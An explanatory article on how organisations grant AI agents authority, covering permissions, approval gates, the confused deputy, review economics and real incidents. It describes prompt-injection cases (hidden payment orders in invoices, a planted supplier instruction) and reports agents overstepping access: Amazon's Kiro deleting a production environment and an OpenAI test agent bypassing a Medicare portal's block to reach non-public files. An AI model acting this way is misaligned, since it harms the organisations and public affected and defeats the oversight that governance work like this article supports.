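# Granting authority to AI agents in banks, defence and critical infrastructure

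## What an organisation grants when it lets an AI agent act

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot that only explains why an invoice is unpaid, an agent with the right access can open the invoice, compare it with the order, write to the supplier and send the money. Banks, defence ministries and the operators of power grids, water works and other critical infrastructure are now deciding which systems agents may enter, what data they may read, and which actions they may take without a person's approval.

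Organisations have let software act for them for decades. Whoever approves a conventional payment script can read its steps beforehand, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works. That makes it harder to apply least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, for as long as the task lasts, because someone has to know what the task needs. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, credits the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

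The range of things an agent can do keeps growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on other systems.

### Capability, permission and authority

Suppose a company uses an AI agent in accounts payable, the office that pays its suppliers. The agent's capability is what it could do if nothing stood in its way, which may include writing a bank transfer file. A permission is a technical right to perform one kind of operation on one resource. The agent's account in the accounting system may have permission to release payments, perhaps because an administrator copied a human clerk's role. The agent's authority is what the organisation has decided the agent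 may do on its behalf. In this case, the finance director set that authority by agreeing only that the agent would prepare payments for someone else to release.

Suppose the agent now releases a payment that the company did not want made, although every access control worked as configured. An unexpected action is any action the organisation did not intend, whether or not the agent's permissions allowed it. If the permissions did allow it, a security log will show the action as normal. Surapani and colleagues likewise note that an agent may hold a valid token (a digital pass that software presents with each request) and still lack the delegated authority for the request it is making.

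Permissions can also be narrower than authority. If the director wants the agent to handle credit notes but nobody has given it access to that part of the system, a clerk in a hurry may lend it a password. The agent's capability also matters, even though nobody grants it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that an agent under strict limits may still widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. The same permissions can therefore be riskier with a more capable model.

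### The parts of a grant

For the accounts-payable agent, a complete grant might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Part of the grant | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| Data | Invoice inbox, open orders, delivery records, supplier list; no payroll |
| Kind of action | Proposes any payment; commits small ones; cannot change a supplier's bank details |
| Money and volume | $2,000 per invoice; $40,000 and 100 payments a day |
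| Duration | Payment rights only during the daily run; the whole grant lapses after 90 days |
| Identity | Its own account, with a link to the head of accounts payable |
| Passing work on | May give a text-reading agent access to one invoice at a time; no further hand-offs |

Even read access is risky, because data can't be taken back once it has left the company, and an agent that reads an inbox also takes in text from strangers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents, recommends permissions narrower than a whole tool or dataset, such as read access to certain rows or the right to run only one function.

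The second row separates proposing, changing and committing. An agent that proposes gives a person a draft and leaves the records alone. An agent that changes alters something inside the organisation, and one that commits binds the organisation to an outside party. The danger does not always increase in that order. Changing the supplier's account number moves no money, but it sends the next payment to the wrong place, even if a human clerk releases that payment properly.

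An action's reversibility matters more, meaning whether someone can undo it, how fast and at what cost. Tomašev and colleagues class a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a drafted email or a flag on a database entry as reversible. They argue for tighter controls on irreversible actions. Reversibility can also change over time. Before the payment run, a clerk can correct the account number in a minute, but afterwards the company needs the receiving bank's help and may not get its money back.

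A cap on single payments does little by itself to limit total spending. If the cap is $2,000 an invoice, an agent that pays 500 invoices in a day can move $1 million without breaking it, which is why the table includes daily totals. A running total is easy to keep inside one payment system but much harder when an agent works through several tools, each of which records only its own share. Surapani and colleagues name aggregate limits as one of the field's two main unsolved gaps, along with enforcement while the agent runs. The same problem arises with data, and Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of what an agent has assembled from many sources and whether the user may see the combined result.

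Tomašev and colleagues propose loosening an agent's caps as it builds a track record, but they acknowledge that an agent can earn a good reputation on easy, low-risk tasks. For example, handling a thousand $200 invoices correctly is little evidence that an agent will handle a $200,000 invoice correctly.

They propose that the length of a permission should depend on the stakes. Routine and reversible work can run on standing permissions. In domains such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, the agent would get just-in-time access that lasts only as long as the task and, where appropriate, requires prior approval from a person or a third party. The accounts-payable agent falls between the two. It can keep its right to read orders all day and hold payment rights for an hour.

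An agent identity is a set of credentials that belongs to the agent itself, so that logs can distinguish its actions from a person's. Many organisations instead let the agent log in as an employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that its members had seen private equity firms run AI assistants on partners' credentials during merger reviews, and insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases the log shows that the human acted. These are members' reports, without firm names or numbers, but with this set-up an investigator looking into a bad claim decision cannot tell from the log whether to retrain the adjuster or withdraw the agent.

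*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei's research centre in Germany, would forbid impersonation and require every agent to act under a user's delegation. The delegation requirement is harder to apply to an overnight payment run, because no user is present. The delegation then has to be traced to whoever owns the grant, in this case the head of accounts payable.

The last row of the table concerns agents that hand work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should never pass on its full set of rights, only those the sub-task requires, so that a break-in at the end of the chain does limited damage. They add rules about which permissions an agent may give away, which they call meta-permissions, because an agent can be competent at its own job but a poor judge of other agents. Ibrahim and Li set a maximum depth for the chain. An agent with a depth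 of zero may not delegate, while one with a depth of one may delegate once, to an agent that must do the work itself. Their list of delegation types also includes delegation that takes effect only after several people have approved it, an arrangement familiar to people who work in payments.

### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person to allow the next action. With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. This second arrangement works only if there is time to intervene, and payments that settle in seconds are complete before the person watching can stop them.

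An agent that asks for approval too often trains people to approve without thinking, and their approval then no longer shows that they agreed to the action. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which criminals send a user repeated confirmation requests until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. Each review also takes staff time, which reduces the labour the agent saves. Both are reasons to put a few approval gates at the irreversible steps rather than one at every step. NIST also mentions work by model providers on "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned course of action in advance instead of being asked at each turn.

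### The confused deputy

Suppose an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it runs the query and answers. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy: someone with weak permissions gets a strongly privileged program to act for them. The salary case comes from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), which also gives it a compact form. Let **R** be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy arises when

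(user, resource) ∉ **R**, but (agent, resource) ∈ **R**,

and the agent acts on the user's request anyway.

An agent's user can be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent, which has it, to use it on the first agent's behalf. The paper considers language models especially likely to comply because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

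The obvious fix is to check the user's rights as well as the agent's. Ibrahim and Li do this with what they call an authorisation envelope. Their agent may access a resource only if a user entitled to that resource has delegated to it, the agent is working in a context that allows access, and the resource falls within the terms of the delegation. The salary request fails the first condition.

Attackers can plant text in a document so that an agent takes it for a command, a technique known as prompt injection. If an authorised clerk tells an agent to process the morning's invoices and one contains a hidden order to pay a different account, a check on permissions lets the payment through, because both the clerk and the agent have the right to make payments. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each decision to draw on a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content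 behind the proposed action came from. In accounts payable, that could mean a rule that nothing received by email is sufficient reason to send money to a new account. The table includes a blunter safeguard against the same risk, which is to deny the agent any right to edit bank details, but the company would also have to make sure that the agent can pay only the accounts on file.

### Why a check at start-up goes stale

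Ibrahim and Li object that OAuth, the widely used standard by which one program receives limited access to another on a user's behalf, fixes the contents of a token when it is issued, so later events do not change them. Suppose an agent logs in at eight in the morning and receives its token. At ten, the purchasing department freezes a supplier it suspects of fraud. At eleven, the agent reaches that supplier's invoice. If the system checked the agent's rights against company policy only at log-in, the payment goes out, because the policy still allowed it at eight.

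Surapani and colleagues would move the check to each tool call, applying the classical principle that a system should verify every access at the point of use. In Ibrahim and Li's version, a user delegates to an agent for one hour, and the system rechecks at each request whether the delegation still holds. The agent loses access when the hour ends or its session leaves the project it belongs to. Tomašev and colleagues add automatic circuit breakers, which would cancel an agent's active tokens along the whole chain of delegation when monitoring flags suspicious behaviour.

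For long tasks, checking an agent's permissions at its next call is not enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents in the middle of their work. It points to "orphaned instances", helper agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that supervised them. Even a check at every call depends on up-to-date records. If the purchasing department announces a payment freeze in a meeting but doesn't enter it in the system until the following week, the check will approve payments in the meantime.

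### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published its concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until April. The paper proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside enterprises, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Much of the text consists of questions about how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle work "on behalf of" a person, and how to tie a human approval to the agent's identity so that neither side can deny it afterwards. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk by one of the concept paper's authors, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

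The later post by Fisher and Galluzzo draws on those comments to describe what is going wrong in practice. People give agents their own passwords. Developers give agents long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them, and leave those keys readable in configuration files and logs. Companies grant broad, role-based access to agents that may try many routes to a goal and could delete datasets in the process. Staff run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, so the agents both impersonate them and have broad access. Organisations then rely on human approval to compensate for these weaknesses. Practitioners recognise this pattern, but NIST gives no figures for how common each practice is.

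NIST holds that OAuth and related standards already provide the foundations, and that newer extensions will supply finer-grained and narrowing permissions. Ibrahim and Li think OAuth is unsuited to chains in which agents delegate to other agents. The two views conflict less than they seem to. An organisation whose agent works under an employee's password is far from reaching the limits of OAuth, and most of the faults NIST lists are that basic. Ibrahim and Li's objection matters later, once agents have their own identities and begin to delegate work.

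The NCCoE has not yet produced finished guidance from this project and is still settling its scope. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

### Who decides

In a company, several people or teams are usually involved in granting authority to an agent. The business owner, here the head of accounts payable or the finance director, wants the work done, sets the money limits and answers for the result. The security team issues the agent's identity and turns the decision into permissions. A risk function, where there is one, challenges the proposal and compares it with the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount of loss it has decided in advance to accept. Internal audit later examines whether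 the controls worked, and normally stays out of the approval so that it does not audit its own decision. The agent's permissions tend to diverge from its authority when the business owner hands the decision over to the security team. For example, the finance director says "prepare payments", and the administrator looks for the nearest existing role.

In US government practice, a single authorising official must sign an authority to operate before a system may go into use. By signing, the official formally accepts the remaining risk.

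## Weighing expected loss against saved labour

An official who accepts a system's remaining risk needs a rough idea of its size. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of each harmful outcome times its cost, summed over all the agent's actions. An organisation can compare this figure with the labour the agent saves and with its own risk appetite.

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, writes the expected loss for a year as

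L = N · q · (1 − d) · l

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, and q is the share of them that are unsafe, such as refunds to people who are not owed them. The containment d is the share of unsafe actions that a control stops before they take effect, and l is the average cost of each one that is not stopped. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a year, 1% of them unsafe, takes 1,000 unsafe actions. If reviewers stop half of these and each of the rest costs $200, the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

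By the same formula, an organisation that wants to keep its loss within an annual appetite A needs containment d of at least 1 − A/(Nql). If A is larger than Nql, the agent stays within the appetite without any control. An audit after payment adds nothing to d, because the money has already gone. Srivastava separately counts any money the audit recovers.

### Why a fixed team of reviewers falls behind

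Srivastava's worked example is an invented refund operation. One case in a hundred is unsafe, each unsafe case that gets through costs $200, and the risk appetite is $300,000 a year. Reviewers can check 600 randomly chosen cases a day, and they catch 85% of the unsafe cases they check (their recall). The first row below is Srivastava's pilot, and the other two apply the same formulas to larger volumes.

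| Cases a day | Unsafe cases a day | Caught a day | Containment needed | Containment achieved | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 2.55 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1 | 58.9% | 51.0% | $357,700 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.1 | 95.9% | 5.1% | $6,927,700 |

At 300 cases a day, the company's expected loss without reviewers would be $219,000 a year. This is within its risk appetite, so the pilot would pass even if the reviewers caught no unsafe cases. Above 600 cases a day, the reviewers have no spare time and catch 5.1 unsafe cases a day, no matter how many more arrive. The expected loss exceeds the company's risk appetite from about 921 cases a day.

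At 1,000 cases a day, the company can solve the problem with 93 more reviews a day. At 10,000, hiring more reviewers would not solve it, because even if people reviewed every case, they would miss 15% of the unsafe ones and the expected loss would be $1,095,000. At that miss rate, reviewing every case stops being enough at about 2,740 cases a day.

The company could instead make every refund wait for approval. No refund would go out unreviewed, but with 1,000 new cases and 600 reviews a day, the backlog would grow by 400 cases a day.

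Another option is to let software screen all the cases and send the suspicious ones to people. Srivastava tests this at 1,644 cases a day, the volume proposed for the full launch. The design contains about 72% of unsafe cases, short of the 75% needed, and the expected loss is $333,033. The company could bring the expected loss back under its limit by handling only 1,400 cases a day, or by capping refunds at $100 if the cap halves the average loss.

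### What a review costs

In the refund example, the agent saves $4 a case compared with manual work. An unreviewed case carries an expected loss of $2 (1% of $200), so the company comes out $2 ahead. A review costs $1.80 and also eliminates half of the $4 saving. Errors that reviewers miss cost another 30 cents a case on average, so each reviewed case leaves the company 10 cents worse off than manual work would.

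On these figures, the company makes more money by checking less. At 1,644 cases a day, random review of 600 cases leaves a net value of $740,220 a year, while having no control leaves $1,200,120. But that option has an expected loss of $1.2 million, four times the limit set by the company's risk appetite. Srivastava tests net value and expected loss separately so that a large saving can't excuse a loss above that limit. Net value already subtracts the expected loss, so the limit makes the company poorer on average. That would be a good objection to the limit if averages were all that mattered.

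Published figures for what oversight costs in practice are scarce. The one that banks and journalists repeat comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs (those that rise with the amount of work) of a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, "frequently" make up only 20 to 25%. McKinsey advises on such projects, and its figures are a general estimate, not taken from one named bank's accounts.

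If the estimate is roughly right, halving review would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about an eighth at most. Managers under pressure to save money will therefore look first at cutting review. A package of measures that includes checking samples instead of every output could more than halve costs, according to ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, a news-agency account of a later McKinsey report. McKinsey cautioned that in regulated banking functions, checking less often is a compliance and risk decision.

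Oversight need not cancel out the whole saving. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and experts review perhaps 10 to 20% of runs. The cost per customer still falls from between $50 and $150 to between $10 and $30. But the saving is also uncertain. Bautzer's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports a warning that token spending could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs. The Free Press Journal's *Banks Could Nearly Triple Their AI Investments In Three Years* cites McKinsey's average payback period of about 10 months across 52 uses of agents in banking, but also a survey in which only 6% of respondents credited AI with a significant share of earnings.

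In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a bank should be able to say which risk each human checkpoint reduces. He wants evidence on where reviewers catch material problems and where they only add delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if reviewers seldom intervene. MongoDB sells to companies that build AI systems, but the advice is sound, and logging what reviewers change would be a simple first step.

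### How many actions to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the amount of review as something to optimise. They write the average cost per action as

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

In this expression, a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, from 0 to 1, and c_r is the cost of one review. h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread, and β sets how much that harm grows as more of the surrounding actions also go unreviewed. The model assumes that a review removes all the harm.

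The book's procurement example shows why an agent's error can be repeated many times. An agent reorders supplies, and one supplier's web page contains a planted instruction to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one bad order.

To find the cheapest share, take the slope of T, which is −c_r + h + 2βha, and set it to zero. That gives

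a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

If the harm from a single unreviewed action is at least as large as the cost of a review, the company should review everything. If the harm is smaller and errors don't spread (β = 0), it should review nothing. Reviewing only some actions can be best only when errors spread and a review costs more than the harm from a single action.

The book plots the result for β = 1.5. When harm is 0.3 of the review cost, a* = 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of actions. When the ratio is 0.8, a* = 0.2/2.4 = 0.08, and they should review nearly all of them. (The text describes the first ratio as "a third", but a third would give 0.67.)

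These percentages are not a suitable basis for policy. Darapaneni and colleagues state that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and Srivastava's inputs are just as synthetic. The share of actions that people should review also depends heavily on β. With the ratio at 0.3, it is zero when β is 0.5 and 61% when β is 3.

How the company defines the cost of a review matters as much. In Srivastava's refund operation, an unreviewed case has an expected loss of $2. If a review costs $1.80, then under the formula the company should review every case. If the cost also includes the $2 of saving that each review uses up, it rises to $3.80, and with β at 1.5 the company should leave 30% of cases unreviewed.

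The model is more useful for comparing classes of action. Darapaneni and colleagues expect a schedule with a different level of autonomy, a, for each class. For some classes, the law sets that level. Where data protection law requires human involvement in a decision with legal effect on a person, a is zero whatever the review costs.

They also take a ceiling for the whole control budget from the economists Gordon and Loeb, who showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, optimal security spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it guards against. In the refund example, 600 reviews a day cost $394,200 a year, or 33% of the $1.2 million loss at full volume. This is under the ceiling, but the reviews still cost more than they save.

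### Asking for more confidence when the stakes are higher

An agent can meet an easy case and a dangerous one in the same minute, so some designers prefer a rule that applies to each action. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions an agent may take alone its delegation envelope. An action falls inside if

Pr(task, evidence, method and authority are all in order) ≥ α(R)

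where R is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent must ask at the edge of the envelope, and outside it must escalate or hold back.

One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by no more than $200, and the seat information is less than 15 minutes old. It may hold the fare and later release it, but it needs approval to buy the ticket.

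Armesto and Kolb don't specify the shape of α, but expected loss suggests one. If the agent is right with probability p, letting it act has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the loss from a mistake, while asking a person costs one review. The agent should therefore act alone only if p is at least 1 minus the review cost divided by the loss. If a review costs $1.80, the agent needs 91% confidence when a mistake would lose $20, 99.1% when it would lose $200, and 99.991% when it would lose $20,000.

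A threshold as high as 99.991% is hard to rely on. The probabilities may come from a model's own judgement, and a company would need an enormous number of similar cases to tell whether an estimate of 99.991% should really be 99.9%. For severe actions, always requiring approval is easier to defend than setting a very high threshold.

A rule that checks actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Armesto and Kolb give the case of someone who may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. Their envelope for a sequence of actions therefore has its own conditions, including cumulative risk. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a working system.

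### What the average leaves out

The hardest input to estimate is q, the share of unsafe actions. In the refund example at 1,000 cases a day, the reviewed operation stays within its appetite only if q is below about 0.84%. At 0.5% the expected loss is $178,850, and at 2% it is $715,400. The company would have to know q to within a fraction of a percentage point, usually before the agent has done the job at scale. Srivastava's method requires evidence for containment but takes q and l as given.

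A rate of unauthorised actions measured in a test is specific to that test's tasks and safeguards. In use, q can change with a new model version or type of customer, and it can jump when a fraudster finds a weakness. Even the same input can produce different answers. ANI reports that this happened in about one run in four in the weakest of the evaluations McKinsey reviewed. A different answer isn't necessarily unsafe, but a single test run without unauthorised actions is weak evidence that an agent will avoid them.

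Errors also cluster. If the unsafe refunds at 1,000 cases a day were independent, the yearly loss would nearly always fall within about $17,000 of the $357,700 average. If they all came from one misread rule and fell in the same fortnight, the formula would give the same average, but the company would face the losses all at once. Clustering can help, because a reviewer who sees the same mistake five times in a morning can stop the agent. But if the reviewers misread the rule too, clustering hurts, because their 85% recall is an average over many kinds of error and may be close to zero for this kind.

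Using a second AI model as the checker makes shared mistakes more likely. If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, 1% get through, but if both miss the same errors, 10% get through. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, an economic theory of the scarcity of human checking, that a model trained on similar material is likely to accept the first model's plausible mistakes. Srivastava proposes giving a second check credit only if someone has measured it on the cases the first one missed.

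Some losses are large enough to end a company. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after an incomplete software update made its system send a flood of unintended orders. Within a week it needed emergency money from outside investors. Darapaneni and colleagues include the episode among their examples of real-world failures. The software was conventional automation rather than AI, but Knight had given it authority to commit the firm's money faster than staff could understand what was happening.

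Suppose a firm puts the chance of losing $400 million in a day at one in 10,000 a year. The expected annual loss is $40,000, well within a $300,000 risk appetite. Even if the estimate is wrong, the firm could run for decades without such a loss, and the first one could bankrupt it. This is the main reason to keep a loss limit separate from the profit calculation, and also why a limit on the *average* loss isn't enough.

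Finance has measures for rare, large losses, such as conditional value at risk, the average loss across the worst few per cent of outcomes. Srivastava mentions this measure as a possible extension but doesn't use it in the test. Calculating it would also depend on guesses about events that have hardly ever happened. A hard cap works without those guesses. The accounts-payable agent's $40,000 daily limit holds even if the estimate of q is badly wrong, provided that the limit is set in the payment system and the agent can't change it.

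### When other people bear the harm

All the calculations so far assume that the company pays for every mistake. Suppose instead that customers bear $150 of each $200 loss in the refund operation, and the company only $50. With the same reviewers and the same risk appetite, the company can now grow to about 2,150 cases a day before its own expected loss reaches $300,000 a year. The total loss is then about $1.2 million a year, of which customers bear $900,000. The company's arithmetic is correct, but it has granted the agent too much authority because it counted only its own losses.

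Catalini and colleagues think this problem will grow. In their account, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, while the cost of checking it falls slowly because checking takes experts' time and some mistakes take years to show. A firm will then rationally deploy agents without verifying their work whenever it expects its own share of the damage to cost less than the checks. They express the volume of bad work that reaches the rest of the economy as

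X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share people can afford to verify, and τ, from 0 to 1, is how closely the agents follow human intent. Take 1,000 units of agent work, 60% of it verified, with τ at 0.95. The bad work comes to 20 units. Now double the agents' work and keep the same reviewers, so that they verify only 30%. The bad work rises to 70 units, although the agents themselves are no worse.

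Such work can look fine for a long time, as when a hedge fund run by agents earns steady returns by taking on a hidden risk of collapse. Another example is the Texas power failure of 2021, which the theory attributes to a market built around short-term prices that had failed to pay for physical resilience. The theory also predicts a shortage of reviewers, because firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would later have the experience to check the agents' work.

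The model is theoretical, and how far it applies depends on the law. A bank that must reimburse its customers, or expects its supervisor to fine it, already bears part of the loss that the model assigns to others. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that return the cost of rare disasters to the firm that deployed the agent. Such rules would correct the refund company's calculation, but a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so for the largest disasters liability must be combined with insurance or a limit on what the agent may do.

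Someone also has to trace the harm to its causes. In the procurement case, Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the overpriced orders resulted from a combination of the supplier's page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to order, and the slow review. Without a record linking those steps, an injured party would struggle to show who should pay.

### When checking costs the worker more than it earns

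Workers' interests can also differ from their organisation's. The 85% recall in the refund example depends on people choosing to check properly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker weighs success against effort. The institution gains or loses more from the result than the worker does, and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

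In the default example, success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the institution, which also loses 0.3 points for each point of effort the worker spends. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If a task takes the worker 3 points of effort by hand and none to delegate, handing it to the AI unchecked loses the worker 1.4 points on average through the lower success rate but saves 3 points of effort, a net gain of 1.6. The institution loses 2.6 points on average and saves 0.9 from the reduced effort, so it is 1.7 points worse off.

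The worker may still check if checking is easy. Huang and colleagues model the chance of catching an AI error as 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is the effort spent on checking and α is the worker's skill at it. For this task, checking is worthwhile for the worker only if α is above 0.19, but some checking benefits the institution once α passes about 0.02. Workers between those two levels skip checks their employer would want, even if they are neither lazy nor overconfident.

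A better AI system can leave an institution worse off. In one example, a task takes 1.2 points of effort and the worker is poor at checking. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand, because they would lose 1.4 points by delegating it. If the success rate rises to 68%, they would lose 0.98 points by delegating, so they switch, and the institution ends up 1.46 points worse off than before the upgrade. In the basic model, workers switch all at once, so managers may not see a gradual decline that would warn them.

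The evidence from real work is thin. Huang and colleagues fit their model to one clinician who read 38 patients' chest X-rays with and without AI help. With AI, the average time per case fell by about a third, but the share of cases in which the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings fell from 44.7% to 39.5% (from 17 cases to 15), which could easily be chance. They present the exercise as a way to set the model's parameters and don't claim it confirms the theory.

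One proposed remedy is to pay workers for checks that the institution can observe. This increases checking in the model, but employers can usually observe only time spent or boxes ticked, and a tired reviewer can spend the time and tick the boxes without reading anything. A company learns more by slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

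## Three incidents: agents acting within and beyond their access

The refund operation is invented, but since late 2025 real agents have done things nobody intended at several organisations. The public record of three incidents is detailed enough to show what access the agents had and where it came from. At Amazon, a coding agent reportedly did damage using permissions it had received from an engineer. In Australia and at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into systems whose owners had never given them access.

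An organisation can limit the harm an agent does within its access by granting it less access, but harm beyond that access is harder to limit because the agent is already doing something nobody permitted.

### Amazon's coding agent

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing division, in mid-December 2025. According to the technology news site GeekWire, four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of servers and settings on which a service runs.

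The AI tools got their access from the engineers. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which draws on the same report, the tools had the same permissions as staff. A second person would normally have to approve the change, but nobody else had to in this case.

In its public reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It neither confirmed nor denied there that the deletion had happened or that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

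The damage was small. Amazon said that the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The region was in mainland China. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources estimated the cost. AWS has not released its internal report on the cause. After the outage, it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

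The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Whether Kiro or the engineer was at fault in the December incident, the remedy is the same. The agent could delete a production environment without anyone else's agreement, and it should not have had that permission. Without it, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, whatever repair it thought best. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a role that is acceptable for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent, because an engineer will usually ask a colleague before deleting a live system. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

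A similar argument followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone then deleted the reference. According to a later Fortune report, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI had not caused it, and that its systems had let a team's error spread further than it should have. An internal email described by Fortune showed that the head of Amazon's e-commerce services still planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

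### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a Services Australia website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

In an internal test, OpenAI gave the agent web access and asked it to research public spending on medicine. The model was unreleased and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent had only an ordinary visitor's access to the Medicare portal. When the site blocked access to certain information, the agent found a way around the block. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

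In its later notice to Services Australia, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or login credentials. Services Australia rated the impact as low.

The agent's behaviour elsewhere was worse than ministers first thought. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described its contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". One of them belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawing on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal.

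According to the same documents, OpenAI had its first internal record of the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company found it only because it was reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face incident. It took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

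OpenAI emailed on 10 September, using an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

Albanese criticised the slow and informal notification, but more than half of the 88 days between the breach and the portal's closure passed before anyone noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". This is uncomfortable for any organisation with an old public website,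 because the agency that ran the site had not noticed a fairly simple intrusion.

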